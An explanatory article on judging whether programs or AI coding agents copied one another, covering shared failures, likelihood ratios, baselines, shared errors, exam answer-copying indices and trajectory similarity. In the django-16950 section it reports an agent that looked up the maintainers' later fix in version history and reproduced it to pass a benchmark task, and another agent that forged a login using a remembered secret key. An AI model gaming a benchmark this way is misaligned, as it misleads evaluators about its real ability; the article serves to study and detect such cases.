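P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(no program fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Multiplying the second by a million gives the expected number of shared failures, which is 127 according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those tests, eight programs failed.

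Some pairs of independently written programs look very suspicious. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed 936. If their failures were independent, we would expect both to fail on 323 × 936 / 1,000,000 tests, or about 0.3. But the Irvine program failed all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed. Although the students were at universities on opposite sides of the country, an investigator who compared the overlap with that prediction would probably accuse one of them of copying.

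Shared failures become much more common when some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and every program fails on 10% of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. But both fail on a hard input with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so they fail together on one input in 10,000. That is 100 times as often, though neither program influenced the other. The difficulty of the input is a common cause in Reichenbach's sense.

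The faults in the code fit this explanation. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson thought the specification had not caused the faults, since earlier use had removed its ambiguities. But they let students consult any reference books they liked, so some of the shared faults may have come from a common source.

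Proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. How often faults are shared seems to vary between projects. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 versions of another program with 61 distinct faults, of which less than 12% were correlated. Most of the correlated faults were trivial and easy to catch by testing.

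Programs written by AI agents also fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running a range of models, and had them write programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to the million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected if failures were independent. The excess looks modest mainly because one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected overlaps. The 17 Rust programs had 419 shared failures, against five expected.

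Even when two programs were written in different languages and each failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 of 146 pairs. Many agents had made the same geometry mistake of taking the circle through three points to be the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues list shared training text as a possible influence, so their result can't distinguish independent convergence from a common source. But it does show that agents' programs can fail on exactly the same inputs without run-time copying.

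### From a match to a probability

As a formula, the likelihood ratio is:

likelihood ratio = P(match, given copying) / P(match, given no copying)

To find the probability that B copied, one also needs a prior, the probability of copying before taking the match into account. Bayes' rule then combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

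Suppose the prior is 10%, and that a certain match appears in 90% of copied pairs and 30% of honest pairs. The likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3, so the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, a probability of only 25%. If the match appears in just 0.1% of honest pairs, the ratio is 900 and the odds become 900 to 9, or about 99%. Counting cases gives the same answers. With a 10% prior, 1,000 pairs consist of 100 copied and 900 honest ones:

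| How often honest pairs match | Copied pairs that match | Honest pairs that match | Share of matches due to copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 270 | 90 / 360 = 25% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 0.9 | 90 / 90.9 = 99% |

The results for copied pairs are the same in both rows, and only the baseline changes. A detector that catches 90% of copies can therefore give nearly conclusive evidence on one task and very weak evidence on another.

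Suppose 60% of agents in the username task write `\Z` without help, the made-up figure used earlier. An agent that copies A's page always writes it, so a copier is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as likely to write `\Z` as an agent working alone. If the prior probability that B copied was 10%, seeing `\Z` in B's solution raises it only to about 16%, so the match is weak evidence of copying.

A likelihood ratio for all scores above a cut-off shouldn't be applied to a pair that only just passes it. Suppose 90% of copied pairs and 1% of honest pairs score above 50%, a ratio of 90. Most of the copied pairs may score above 80%, while most of the honest pairs that pass the cut-off score only just above 50%. If 4% of copied pairs and 0.8% of honest pairs score between 50% and 55%, a pair that scores 52% has a ratio of only 5. With a 10% prior probability of copying, a ratio of 5 raises the probability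 to 36%, whereas a ratio of 90 would raise it to 91%.

P(match, given no copying) has to cover every innocent explanation for a match, including memory and shared sources. An investigator who counts only coincidence will underestimate this probability and therefore overestimate the ratio.

### Comparing everyone with everyone

A batch search compares so many pairs that even rare coincidences will turn up. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n agents, so 100 agents make 4,950 pairs. If 0.1% of honest pairs match, the search will flag about five pairs even when nobody has copied.

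The number of pairs also affects the prior. Suppose exactly one of the 4,950 pairs involves copying, and the detector catches it 90% of the time. On average, the search flags 0.9 copied pairs and 4.9 independent ones, so a flagged pair has about a 15% chance of being the copied one. With a 10% prior, the same match and the same likelihood ratio of 900 gave 99%. A 10% prior may be reasonable for a named pair if B's log shows a visit to A's page, but not for a pair chosen only because it topped the ranking.

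Teachers deal with this by reading a lot of code. Dickey relates Kevin Chen's account of a class of about 250 students in which MOSS flagged around 1,000 pairs. Teaching assistants narrowed these to about 100 suspicious cases, then to between 20 and 40 confirmed ones. Some of the cases they dropped may have involved copying, since instructors tend to pursue only the clearest.

Another remedy is a stricter cut-off, but to keep the expected number of false alarms among 4,950 pairs down to 0.05, honest pairs would have to match only about once in 100,000 comparisons. Few investigators could check such a rate, and a cut-off that high would miss most rewritten copies. It is usually better to use the search to find candidate pairs and then test them with evidence it didn't use, such as the agents' logs. It also helps to ask a narrower question. Comparing 100 agents with A's published solution takes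 only 100 comparisons, and if honest pairs match 0.1% of the time, the expected number of false alarms is 0.1.

### Building a baseline for one task

Similarity scores for independent solutions differ so much between tasks that each task needs its own baseline. The first step is to remove everything the agents received with the task, such as template code, function headers and supplied helper functions. For example, Knight and Leveson gave all their students the same function for comparing decimal numbers, which any comparison of the programs' text would have to leave out. The Purdue staff ignored a ready-made routine for reading input quickly. The comparison should also leave out standard algorithms that the rules allow agents to look up, or at least not count them towards the score.

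The next step is to collect solutions from agents that had no access to one another's work. These can come from runs made before A published its solution, or from new, isolated runs without network access. The agents should match B as closely as possible in model, tools and instructions, because their solutions are meant to show what B would have written without A. Students' programs are not a substitute, as GPT-4's tic-tac-toe programs showed, because models that learned from the same text may write more alike than students do.

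The investigator then scores the honest pairs with the same detector and settings used for the suspected pair, and sets the cut-off from the results. Fifty honest solutions make 1,225 pairs. If 12 of these score above 48%, a cut-off of 48% has a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The investigator should fix the cut-off, like the detector's settings, before anyone looks at the suspected pair. Estimating the other half of the likelihood ratio requires known copies, which the investigator can make by giving A's solution to agents and asking them to disguise it.

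However, the 1,225 pairs come from only 50 solutions, so they carry much less information than 1,225 independent comparisons would. One unusually conventional program can produce dozens of high scores. When B is accused of copying A, a better baseline is how similar each honest run is to A's solution. More honest runs will come close to that solution if it is the obvious program than if it is a strange one, and an average over all pairs hides this difference.

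The number of honest runs in the baseline limits how strong the evidence of copying can be. If none of n independent honest runs matches A's solution, the true rate of honest matches could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After fifty runs without a match, the rate could therefore be as high as 6%. If copies match 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio could then be as low as 15, which raises a 10% prior probability of copying to about 63%. Supporting the 0.1% rate behind the 99% figure would require about 3,000 honest runs of the same task without a match.

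## Shared mistakes and arbitrary details as evidence

Similarity detectors ignore variable names and comments because a copier can easily change them. But when a copier doesn't change them, they are good evidence of copying. If agent B's username fix contains the same oddly worded comment as agent A's, the comment is better evidence than a shared `\Z`, because nothing in the task required that wording.

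### The argument

The argument from arbitrary details has four steps:

1. Correct solutions agree wherever the task requires it, whether or not anyone copied.
2. A detail that the task doesn't require could have been different, and the solution would still have worked.
3. Agents working independently seldom choose the same unusual option for such a detail.
4. An agent that copies a solution often keeps the detail.

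A match on such a detail is therefore more likely if one solution influenced the other, or if something earlier influenced both. This argument doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities.

Suppose A wrote the comment "a stray newline slips past the dollar sign" above its pattern, and one independent run in 1,000 would produce the same words. If copiers keep the comment half the time, finding it in B's code gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.001 = 500, which raises a 10% prior probability of copying to 98%. If B's code lacks the comment, the probability falls only to about 5%, because half of all copiers would have dropped it.

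Some kinds of detail are better evidence than others:

| Shared detail | Why independent agents might agree | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Order of independent statements | Both follow the order of the task description | Usually weak |
| Variable names | Convention, or names in the surrounding code | Weak unless the names are odd |
| The same bug | The problem invites that mistake | Anywhere from weak to very strong |
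| Comment wording | Stock phrases | Strong if the comment is long and specific |
| Unused code | Habit, or template code supplied with the task | Strong if the code has no purpose in either program |

Three independent statements can appear in only six orders, so a matching order is weak evidence of copying even if agents choose the order at random. Unused code is stronger evidence when it had a purpose in A's program. If B's program contains a helper function that A wrote for a feature B's program lacks, the helper also suggests that B copied A rather than the reverse.

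A shared bug is strong evidence of copying only if there is no natural way to make the mistake. The geometry mistake that Ron and colleagues' agents shared is easy to make. Two programs that both gave the radius of the Earth as 6,317 km instead of 6,371 km would be much harder to explain without copying.

The surrounding code can also determine details that the task leaves open. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) compared ChatGPT's code with existing code under copyleft licences. In several cases, ChatGPT's code came closer to the original when the prompt included the rest of the original's class. Two agents that repair the same project both see its names and conventions, so a match on these is weak evidence of copying.

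### Shared errors in manuscripts

Editors of ancient texts have long used shared mistakes to work out which manuscripts descend from which. Before printing, scribes copied books by hand and passed on one another's errors. Two manuscripts that share a correct reading may each have inherited it from the original, so the agreement doesn't show that they are closely related. If they share an error that two scribes are unlikely to make independently, one probably descends from the other, or both from a lost copy that contained it. The classicist Paul Maas, whose *Textkritik* appeared in 1927, called such a mistake a conjunctive error.

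Editors discount mistakes that scribes often make independently. When the same word occurs twice on a page, for example, a scribe's eye can jump from the first occurrence to the second and skip the text between them. Two manuscripts may therefore have the same gap because two scribes independently made the same slip.

The distinction between an original reading and a later error also matters for agents. If A and B both pasted the maintainers' patch, both solutions will contain every detail of it, even the odd ones. Only something A added or got wrong can show that B copied A. Maas also held that a manuscript derives from another if it has all the other's errors and at least one of its own. This rule is less reliable for agents because they can correct what they copy. B's extra error might be one that A found and fixed when A copied B, so the investigator also needs to know which solution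 came first.

### Answer copying in exams

Examiners face the same problem when they look for copying on multiple-choice tests. Two good students will agree on most answers because most of their answers are right, so some early methods counted only shared wrong answers. The blog *Posts on psychometrics* describes a 1993 review in which Robert Frary criticised one of these methods, error similarity analysis, for ignoring matching correct answers, the students' overall performance, and how attractive each wrong option was. If 80% of the students who miss a question choose the same wrong option, a match on that option is weak evidence of copying.

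Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, trace later methods to two indices that Frary, Tideman and Watts published in 1977. These count all matching answers, right or wrong, and flag pairs with too many. James Wollack's omega, from 1997, is a refinement of them:

ω = (observed matches − expected matches) / standard deviation of the number of matches

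Let c be the suspected copier and s the suspected source. For each question i, πᵢ is the probability that c would choose the same option as s without copying. If M is the observed number of matches,

ω = (M − Σπᵢ) / √(Σπᵢ(1 − πᵢ))

The probabilities come from a nominal response model, which lets the appeal of each option depend on a student's skill, θ. Each option v has an intercept ξ, which determines how popular it is with students of average skill, and a slope λ, which determines how its popularity changes with skill:

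P(student chooses v) = exp(ξᵥ + λᵥθ) / sum of the same expression over all options

Here is an invented question with three options, of which A is correct:

| Option | Intercept | Slope | Weak student (θ = −1) | Average student (θ = 0) | Strong student (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 33% | 67% | 87% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 33% | 24% | 12% |
| C | −1 | −1 | 33% | 9% | 2% |

If s chose C, πᵢ is 33% for a weak suspect but only 2% for a strong one, so a match on C is much more surprising from a strong suspect.

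Suppose s answered 30 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly on a 50-question test. For simplicity, suppose also that c would match each correct answer with probability 0.7 and each incorrect one with probability 0.1.

- Expected matches: 30 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.1 = 23
- Variance: 30 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 8.1
- Standard deviation: √8.1 = 2.85

If c and s gave the same answer 35 times, ω = (35 − 23) / 2.85 = 4.2. On a long test without copying, ω approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value this high would occur in about one in 80,000 pairs. If the examiner suspected the pair beforehand, a cut-off of 2.33, or 30 matches, gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

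This version of the index treats s's answers as fixed, so swapping the two students can change the result. It suits cases with a known source, such as A's published page. If two students may have worked together, a symmetric version is more appropriate. The symmetric version calculates πᵢ by multiplying the two students' probabilities of choosing each option and adding the products.

Romero and colleagues tested several indices on simulations based on 12 national exams for Colombian schoolchildren. Among the indices that kept to their stated false-alarm rate, the version that treats s's answers as fixed detected the most copying. On the real exams, it found less copying in rooms with stricter supervision, as expected if the index works, although supervision was not assigned at random. They treat a high value as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, partly because students with very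 similar schooling tend to give similar answers.

An investigator could apply omega to programs by treating each arbitrary detail in A's solution as a test question and estimating the probabilities πᵢ from isolated runs of agents like B. Listing the details before looking at B's program matters, because almost any two programs share something unusual. If A's program contains 200 details, each with a 1% chance of appearing in an independent program, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Omega accounts for this by counting the details that don't match as well as those that do.

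However, ω counts common and rare matches equally. In the exam example, 35 matches give the same ω whether five or 14 of them are wrong answers. But a copied answer always matches, so copying makes a match 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as probable if the answer is right and 1/0.1, or 10, times as probable if it is wrong. Romero and colleagues proved that flagging high totals is the most powerful test when the probabilities are known, but only among tests based on the total. A likelihood ratio calculated from the individual details makes better use of the rare ones.

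Both methods also assume that the details are independent. If three variable names each have a 10% chance of matching, all three would then match one time in 1,000. But an agent that chooses one of the same names as A will probably choose the others too. If each further match has an 80% chance after the first, the probability of all three is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 6%.

### Striking similarity

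Copyright law has a version of this argument. Normally, the claimant must show both that the accused had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Without evidence of access, a court can still find copying if the similarity is so striking that it rules out independent creation. This standard has no precise definition, but courts consider how unusual, intricate or complex the shared parts are, and whether both works contain the same errors.

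Courts also set aside similarities that the task imposes. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) describes the American case Computer Associates v. Altai, in which the court removed everything that efficiency or external constraints dictated before comparing the two programs.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, turned striking similarity into a test for code written by language models. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so proving access is difficult. The researchers therefore looked for a level of similarity that a model would not reach on code it had never seen. They used WizardCoder, a model with public training data, and compared two groups of Python functions:

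- The first group was a random sample of 10,000 functions from WizardCoder's training data, each with a description and a body of more than six lines.
- The second group came from projects whose licences had kept them out of the training data. The researchers also removed any function that resembled something in the training data.

WizardCoder had to write the body of each function, given everything else, including the imports and the description. The difference between the two groups indicated how much similarity to expect from memorisation and how much from ordinary programming. Xu and colleagues used this difference to set a standard for striking similarity, then applied it to 14 models. Even for the best performers, 0.88% to 2.01% of outputs were strikingly similar to existing open-source code.

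LiCoEval's main strength is that it measures a baseline instead of assuming one. But WizardCoder solved only about half the problems on a standard coding test, and better models may come closer to a human programmer's solution without having seen it. The second group also excludes many routine functions, because these tend to have near-copies in the training data, so a standard based on the more unusual functions that remain may be too low for routine ones. A match that passes the standard suggests the model has seen the code or a copy of it, but doesn't show which copy.

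### The django-16950 transcript

One run on a real SWE-bench task shows what a shared comment can prove. In *Django Admin with Inlines not using UUIDField default value*, Metzinger reported a bug in Django's administration pages. Each of his records had a primary key and a second unique code that Django generates automatically. When he created a record together with entries that referred to it by that code, Django erased the code and the save failed.

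With the maintainers' fix, Django now erases the code only if the code is the record's primary key or the user has submitted no form data. The maintainers also added a comment explaining the condition.

The transcript appears in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated transcript scanners. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched the project's version history and found a later commit (a saved change), eed096574f, that contained the official fix. It opened the commit at message 69, noted that its own copy of the code lacked the fix, and wrote that this was what it needed to implement. By message 86, it had written the same patch, including the explanatory comment.

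If only the final patch had survived, the first half of the condition would be weak evidence of copying, because it follows from the bug. A public comment on Metzinger's report had already suggested that Django stop erasing the field when it isn't the primary key. The exception for missing form data is less obvious, but the existing tests or the way Django builds its forms might lead an agent to it. The wording of the code comment would be the best evidence that the patch came from the maintainers' code, because neither the bug nor the tests require any particular wording.

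The comment still can't show how their code reached the agent. The fix was public, so the model may have met it in training, as Gemini 3 Flash apparently had with the username patch. Some invented numbers show how little the comment helps with this question:

| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability of the same comment | Probability after the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time copying | 10% | 90% | 75% |
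| Memorisation | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Independent work | 80% | 0.0001% | about 0% |

The match almost rules out independent work, which was initially the most probable explanation. But it favours run-time copying over memorisation by only three to one.

The transcript shows the agent reading the patch, stating that it would implement it and then reproducing it, which resolves much of the uncertainty left by the text alone. The model might also have remembered the patch, but its solution depended on the maintainers' work either way.

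In another of Mohl and colleagues' transcripts, an agent attacking a data-viewing program called D-Tale wrote that the program's secret key "is known to be 'Dtale'" and used that key to forge a login. The key appeared in neither the task nor any tool output, so the agent had probably learned it in training, although a key that is just the program's name is also easy to guess.

### Arbitrary details that are common habits

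The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that independent agents seldom choose the same detail. A detail that looks arbitrary to a human reader may be a habit that many models share. *DevBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, notes that the training data of modern code models overlaps substantially, and models can even agree on wrong answers more often than by chance. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how rare the detail is among comparable models. If a helper function is named `_normalize_input` in 40% of their independent runs, a match on that name is weak evidence of copying, even if only one human programmer in 1,000 would choose it.

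Moumoula and colleagues found that even details chosen for their rarity may not distinguish copies from independent work. They had coding agents rewrite six open-source Python projects from scratch, with the original code available throughout. Each of three agents rewrote every project three times, for a total of 54 rewrites. The researchers compiled a "fingerprint" of each original from its external libraries and distinctive text strings, numbers, function names and settings, then measured how much of it each rewrite retained.

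The fingerprints distinguished rewrites from unrelated projects, but not from independent versions of the same project. Rewrites retained 48% of the original's fingerprint on average, while unrelated projects contained 13% of it. One of the researchers had written an independent version of each project from a specification, without copying the original. On a closely related set of details, these independent versions contained 50% of the original's fingerprint on average, and the rewrites 45%. Programs that do the same job can share such details without copying. Any face-swapping program, for example, will probably use the same few image-processing libraries and refer to the same models by name.

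The researchers also calculated how often a randomly chosen rewrite would retain more than a randomly chosen independent version. A useful signal would score close to 1, and chance would give 0.5. The fingerprint scored 0.40 and the list of imported libraries scored 0.45.

These estimates are imprecise because there were only six independent versions, all by the same person. The true fingerprint score could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.67. The researcher also extended the independent versions after the team had seen the first results. On one project, this turned an 8-percentage-point lead for the rewrites into a 3-point lead for the independent version. On another, a tool for setting up private networks, the rewrites clearly retained more than the independent version, so fingerprints may work for some projects. Versions written by a person also can't show how often comparable agents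 would choose the same details. Measuring that would require agents to work from the specification alone.

A lack of shared details does not show that B worked independently either, because an agent can remove them while rewriting. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings, released an AI-assisted rewrite under a more permissive licence. When the original author objected, the maintainer cited a JPlag similarity of at most 1.29% to the previous version. In Moumoula and colleagues' experiment, 22 of the 54 rewrites scored no higher against their originals than unrelated rewrites could score against each other, although the agents had access to the original code. The scores also varied so much between runs that anyone wanting a low one could try again. For every combination of project and agent, at least one of the three rewrites scored below 25%.

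## Comparing how two agents worked

An agent can rewrite copied code until little of the original wording remains, but its transcript still shows how it arrived at the result. In the username task, agents A and B might both submit `\Z`. A might have tried several usernames on the command line, found one that wrongly passed, and edited the pattern, while B edited the pattern straight away. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a paper on identifying the model inside a coding agent from its behaviour, notes that two agents can produce the same correct patch but inspect, edit, test and recover from errors differently.

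A trajectory also offers more to compare than a short patch. The username fix changes one line in two places, but the run that produced it may have dozens of steps, and at many of them the agent could have acted differently. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, tested how distinctive these choices are by comparing ten agents on SWE-bench tasks. An agent here means a model inside a particular scaffold, the surrounding program that supplies its tools and instructions. Most agents averaged between 13 and 65 steps per task. A classifier trained on the agents' habits matched an unseen run to the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. It did almost as well on tasks it had not been trained on, so it was recognising habits rather than the demands of particular tasks.

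These habits make copying harder to detect. If an agent works in much the same way on every task, two agents with similar habits will have similar trajectories even if neither has seen the other's work.

### Measuring similarity between trajectories

Agents have different tools with different names, so a comparison needs common labels. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) treat a trajectory as a series of steps, each with a thought, an action and a result. They sorted the actions of three software agents into eight categories, such as searching, generating a fix and running tests, and looked for recurring sequences of four actions. About 8% of the actions fitted no category. Broader categories make unrelated runs look more alike, just as broader tokens make unrelated programs look more alike to a code-similarity detector.

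With common labels in place, the simplest measure is Tool Sequence Similarity, which Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, defines for two runs as

Tool Sequence Similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer sequence)

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of tool names into the other. Here are two runs:

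- Agent A: search, open, edit, test
- Agent B: search, edit, test

Deleting "open" from A's sequence gives B's, so the distance is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If B had taken all four steps but tested before editing, the distance would be 2 and the similarity 0.5. Swapping two steps therefore lowers the similarity more than omitting one. For a group of runs, Yagubyan averages the similarity over all pairs.

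Two runs can use the same tools for different purposes, so he also measures Argument Consistency. Arguments are the values an agent passes to a tool, such as a file name or a search phrase. For a single step,

Argument Consistency = argument values that both calls share / all distinct argument values in the two calls

Suppose both agents send an email to Alice with the subject "Meeting", but A writes "Moved to 3pm" and B writes "It's now at 3pm". The emails share two values, the recipient and the subject. The two different messages bring the total to four distinct values, so the consistency is 2/4 = 0.5. The final figure is the average consistency over every step that both runs reach.

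Argument Consistency pairs steps by position, which makes it sensitive to a single missing step. In the first example, A's second and third steps are "open" and "edit", but B's are "edit" and "test". Even if B's calls have the same arguments as A's corresponding calls, only the first step matches, and the consistency is 1/3. An investigator would do better to line up matching tool calls before comparing their arguments.

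### How much one agent varies between runs

Before comparing two agents, it helps to know how similar one agent's runs are to each other. Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as finding a contact, scheduling a meeting or calculating the value of an inventory, for 1,140 runs in total. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. The temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, was 1.0, the default for most providers.

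On average, two runs of the same model on the same task had a Tool Sequence Similarity of 0.87 and an Argument Consistency of 0.69. The figures depended on the type of task:

| Type of task | Tool Sequence Similarity | Argument Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Several different tools | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Finding information | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Calculation | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.79 | 0.52 |

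Yagubyan concludes that agents settle on a procedure but vary in the details, such as search phrases and date formats. But part of the gap between the two measures comes from how they are defined. Two runs that call different tools at the same step usually share no arguments, so calling different tools also lowers Argument Consistency.

If A and B use the same model, a similarity of 0.87 on tasks like these is no evidence of copying, because it is roughly the baseline similarity for trajectories. The baseline also depends on the model. GPT-4.1-mini averaged a similarity of 0.92 and 1.6 different tool sequences in ten runs, while Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.71 and 3.3. A score of 0.87 would therefore be ordinary for two GPT-4.1-mini runs but somewhat high for two Llama runs.

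These numbers probably don't apply to longer tasks. Even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, whereas Oderinwale's coding agents averaged at least 13 steps. Yagubyan also found that 60% of the differences between runs first appeared in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring those steps closely. But in runs this short, the first two steps are often most of the run. In a long software repair, agents could start the same way and diverge later.

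Successful runs may be more alike than failed ones. When a model's tool sequences on a task had a similarity of at least 0.90, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 61% when they were less similar. Easy tasks probably raise both similarity and success rates, because they leave less room for variety and error. If both runs in a suspected pair succeeded, the baseline should therefore also come from successful runs. Otherwise, the pair will look more suspicious than it is.

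The agents' closing messages varied much more than their actions. Fewer than 5% were identical, even when the tool sequences were the same. An identical long closing message is therefore harder to explain by habit than an identical tool sequence.

### Asking a model to compare strategies

Tool names and arguments don't fully describe a strategy. To find the username bug, one agent might try names on the command line and another might write a test, though both follow the same plan of reproducing the bug before fixing it. Some researchers therefore ask a language model to read two solutions and decide whether they use the same approach.

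*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked such a judge against people, using written solutions to mathematics problems rather than agents' trajectories. Two annotators independently labelled whether the correct solutions in each of 80 pairs used the same approach. They agreed on 64 pairs, and the researchers settled the other 16. GPT-5.2 matched the final labels on 68 of the 80 pairs (85%). It disagreed on only two of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed, which leaves ten disagreements among the 16 disputed pairs. In this test, the judge was reliable only on the pairs that people found easy to label.

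Standard measures of word overlap and embedding similarity performed worse. Lee and colleagues found that rewording a solution was enough to make two solutions with the same approach score as less similar than two with different approaches. Their main conclusions held when they replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 5.

The verdict also depends on what the judge counts as a different strategy. The prompt in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) defines two approaches as distinct only if their core methods are recognisably different. The prompt in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also defines solutions as different if they share a general approach but differ in crucial intermediate steps. The two ways of finding the username fault would probably count as the same strategy under the first prompt and as different strategies under the second. An investigator who reports a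 judge's verdict therefore needs to report the prompt too.

Using models to compare full trajectories brings further problems. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists several biases in models that choose the better of two trajectories, including a preference for longer ones and a failure to notice wrong argument values. A judge that overlooks arguments could miss whether an agent opened the project's code or A's solution. Judges may also disagree with each other. When Oderinwale had models classify agents' procedures, classifiers from different model families agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

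### Mandatory and optional tools

Some steps appear in every successful run because the task requires them. To cancel a flight, for example, an agent has to call the cancellation tool. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tries to set these steps aside. The method is meant to detect distillation rather than run-time copying, but required steps pose the same problem in both cases.

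For each task, they collect the tools that each successful model used:

- A tool is mandatory if every successful model used it.
- A tool is optional if some successful models used it and others did not.

They then calculate the share of optional tools on which two models made the same choice, either because both used the tool or because both skipped it. Suppose three models successfully cancel a flight:

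| Model | Looks up the customer | Checks the reservation | Cancels the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes |

Only the cancellation is mandatory, which leaves two optional steps. A and B made the same choice about checking the reservation but not about looking up the customer, so their agreement is 1/2.

This result depends on which other models are included, even if A's and B's own runs stay the same. Without C, checking the reservation would count as mandatory, because both remaining models did it. The customer look-up would be the only optional tool, and the agreement between A and B would fall to zero. Adding a fourth model that also searches for other flights would instead make flight search an optional tool that A and B both skipped, raising their agreement to 2/3.

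Yang and colleagues tested this by repeatedly removing two models at random from their much larger sample. The agreement scores varied by only 1.5% to 2.8% of their average, and the models' ranking stayed the same. The method therefore seems stable when the sample is large and only a few models change. The test doesn't cover a sample of three or four models, or one that leaves out every model with a certain habit.

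Defining mandatory tools by what models do also has a deeper problem. If every model in the sample learned the same unnecessary check from the same training data, the method will classify the check as mandatory and ignore it, even though this is the kind of shared habit the method is meant to detect. A better test of whether a tool is necessary would be to remove it and see whether agents can still complete the task.

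Even so, separating out the mandatory tools makes a large difference. When Yang and colleagues included them, agreement between Claude and other companies' models rose by an average of 12.2 percentage points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, went from 66.7% to 82.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 stayed at 87.5%. Most of the apparent difference between the two disappeared because both needed the same tools to complete the tasks.

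### Action Graph Similarity and Response Pattern Similarity

Agreement on optional tools is one of three parts of Action Graph Similarity. To calculate the other two, Yang and colleagues turn each run into a graph in which every tool call is a point. One kind of link connects each call to the next, and another connects a call to any later call that uses its output. A language model classifies whether a value came from an earlier call or the agent already had it, and it was right on 96% of a sample of 50 links.

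The second part compares the models' habits between one call and the next, using three rates:

- how often the agent looks something up immediately after changing a record;
- how often it looks something up immediately before changing one;
- how often it retries the same tool after an error.

The third part compares how the agents pass information between calls. It uses the share of calls that rely on earlier outputs, the length of the longest chain of such calls, and, among the outputs that later calls use, the share used by two or more.

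For each of these two parts, Yang and colleagues treat the three numbers as a vector, calculate the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors, and average the result over all tasks. Cosine similarity depends on the vectors' direction but not their length. The overall score is the average of the three parts.

Cosine similarity can be high even when two agents behave very differently. Suppose one agent looks things up before and after 20% of its changes, another does so for every change, and neither ever retries after an error. Their vectors, (0.2, 0.2, 0) and (1, 1, 0), point in the same direction, so they get a perfect score of 1. In the third part, the chain length is a whole number while the other two values can't exceed 1, so the chain length can dominate the score. For example, an agent with values of 0.5, 3 and 0.2 and another with 1, 5 and 0.5 would score more than 0.99. This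 may be one reason why 16 of the 18 models in the study scored at least 85% on this part, and it means a high score there is weak evidence of a connection.

Response Pattern Similarity compares what the agents write. Runs can differ greatly in length, so a language model first sorts each agent's messages and reasoning into five stages: identifying the customer, asking for missing information, carrying out the task, asking for confirmation, and reporting the result. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compares the two agents within each stage that both runs contain. It scores their wording, their sentence structure and how their stated intentions relate to their actions, and gives an overall score from 1 to 5. Response Pattern Similarity is the average of these overall scores.

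Sorting by stage cut the variation between repeated scores by about half. But Yang and colleagues also had a second model, DeepSeek-V3, score 50 of the same comparisons. The two judges gave the same score only 46% of the time, though their scores were within one point 94% of the time. The prompt also describes the task as looking for signs of distillation, which may make the judge more likely to find them. Small differences in this measure therefore don't mean much.

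### Results for 18 models

Yang and colleagues compared 18 models from eight companies with a single reference model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before acting. The 18 include several versions of the same model with different reasoning settings. The agents handled 150 customer-service tasks, 50 each for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The table shows some of the results:

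| Model | Optional tools | Habits between calls | Use of earlier outputs | Action Graph Similarity | Response Pattern Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (no thinking) | 79.1% | 79.9% | 94.0% | 84.3% | 3.87 |
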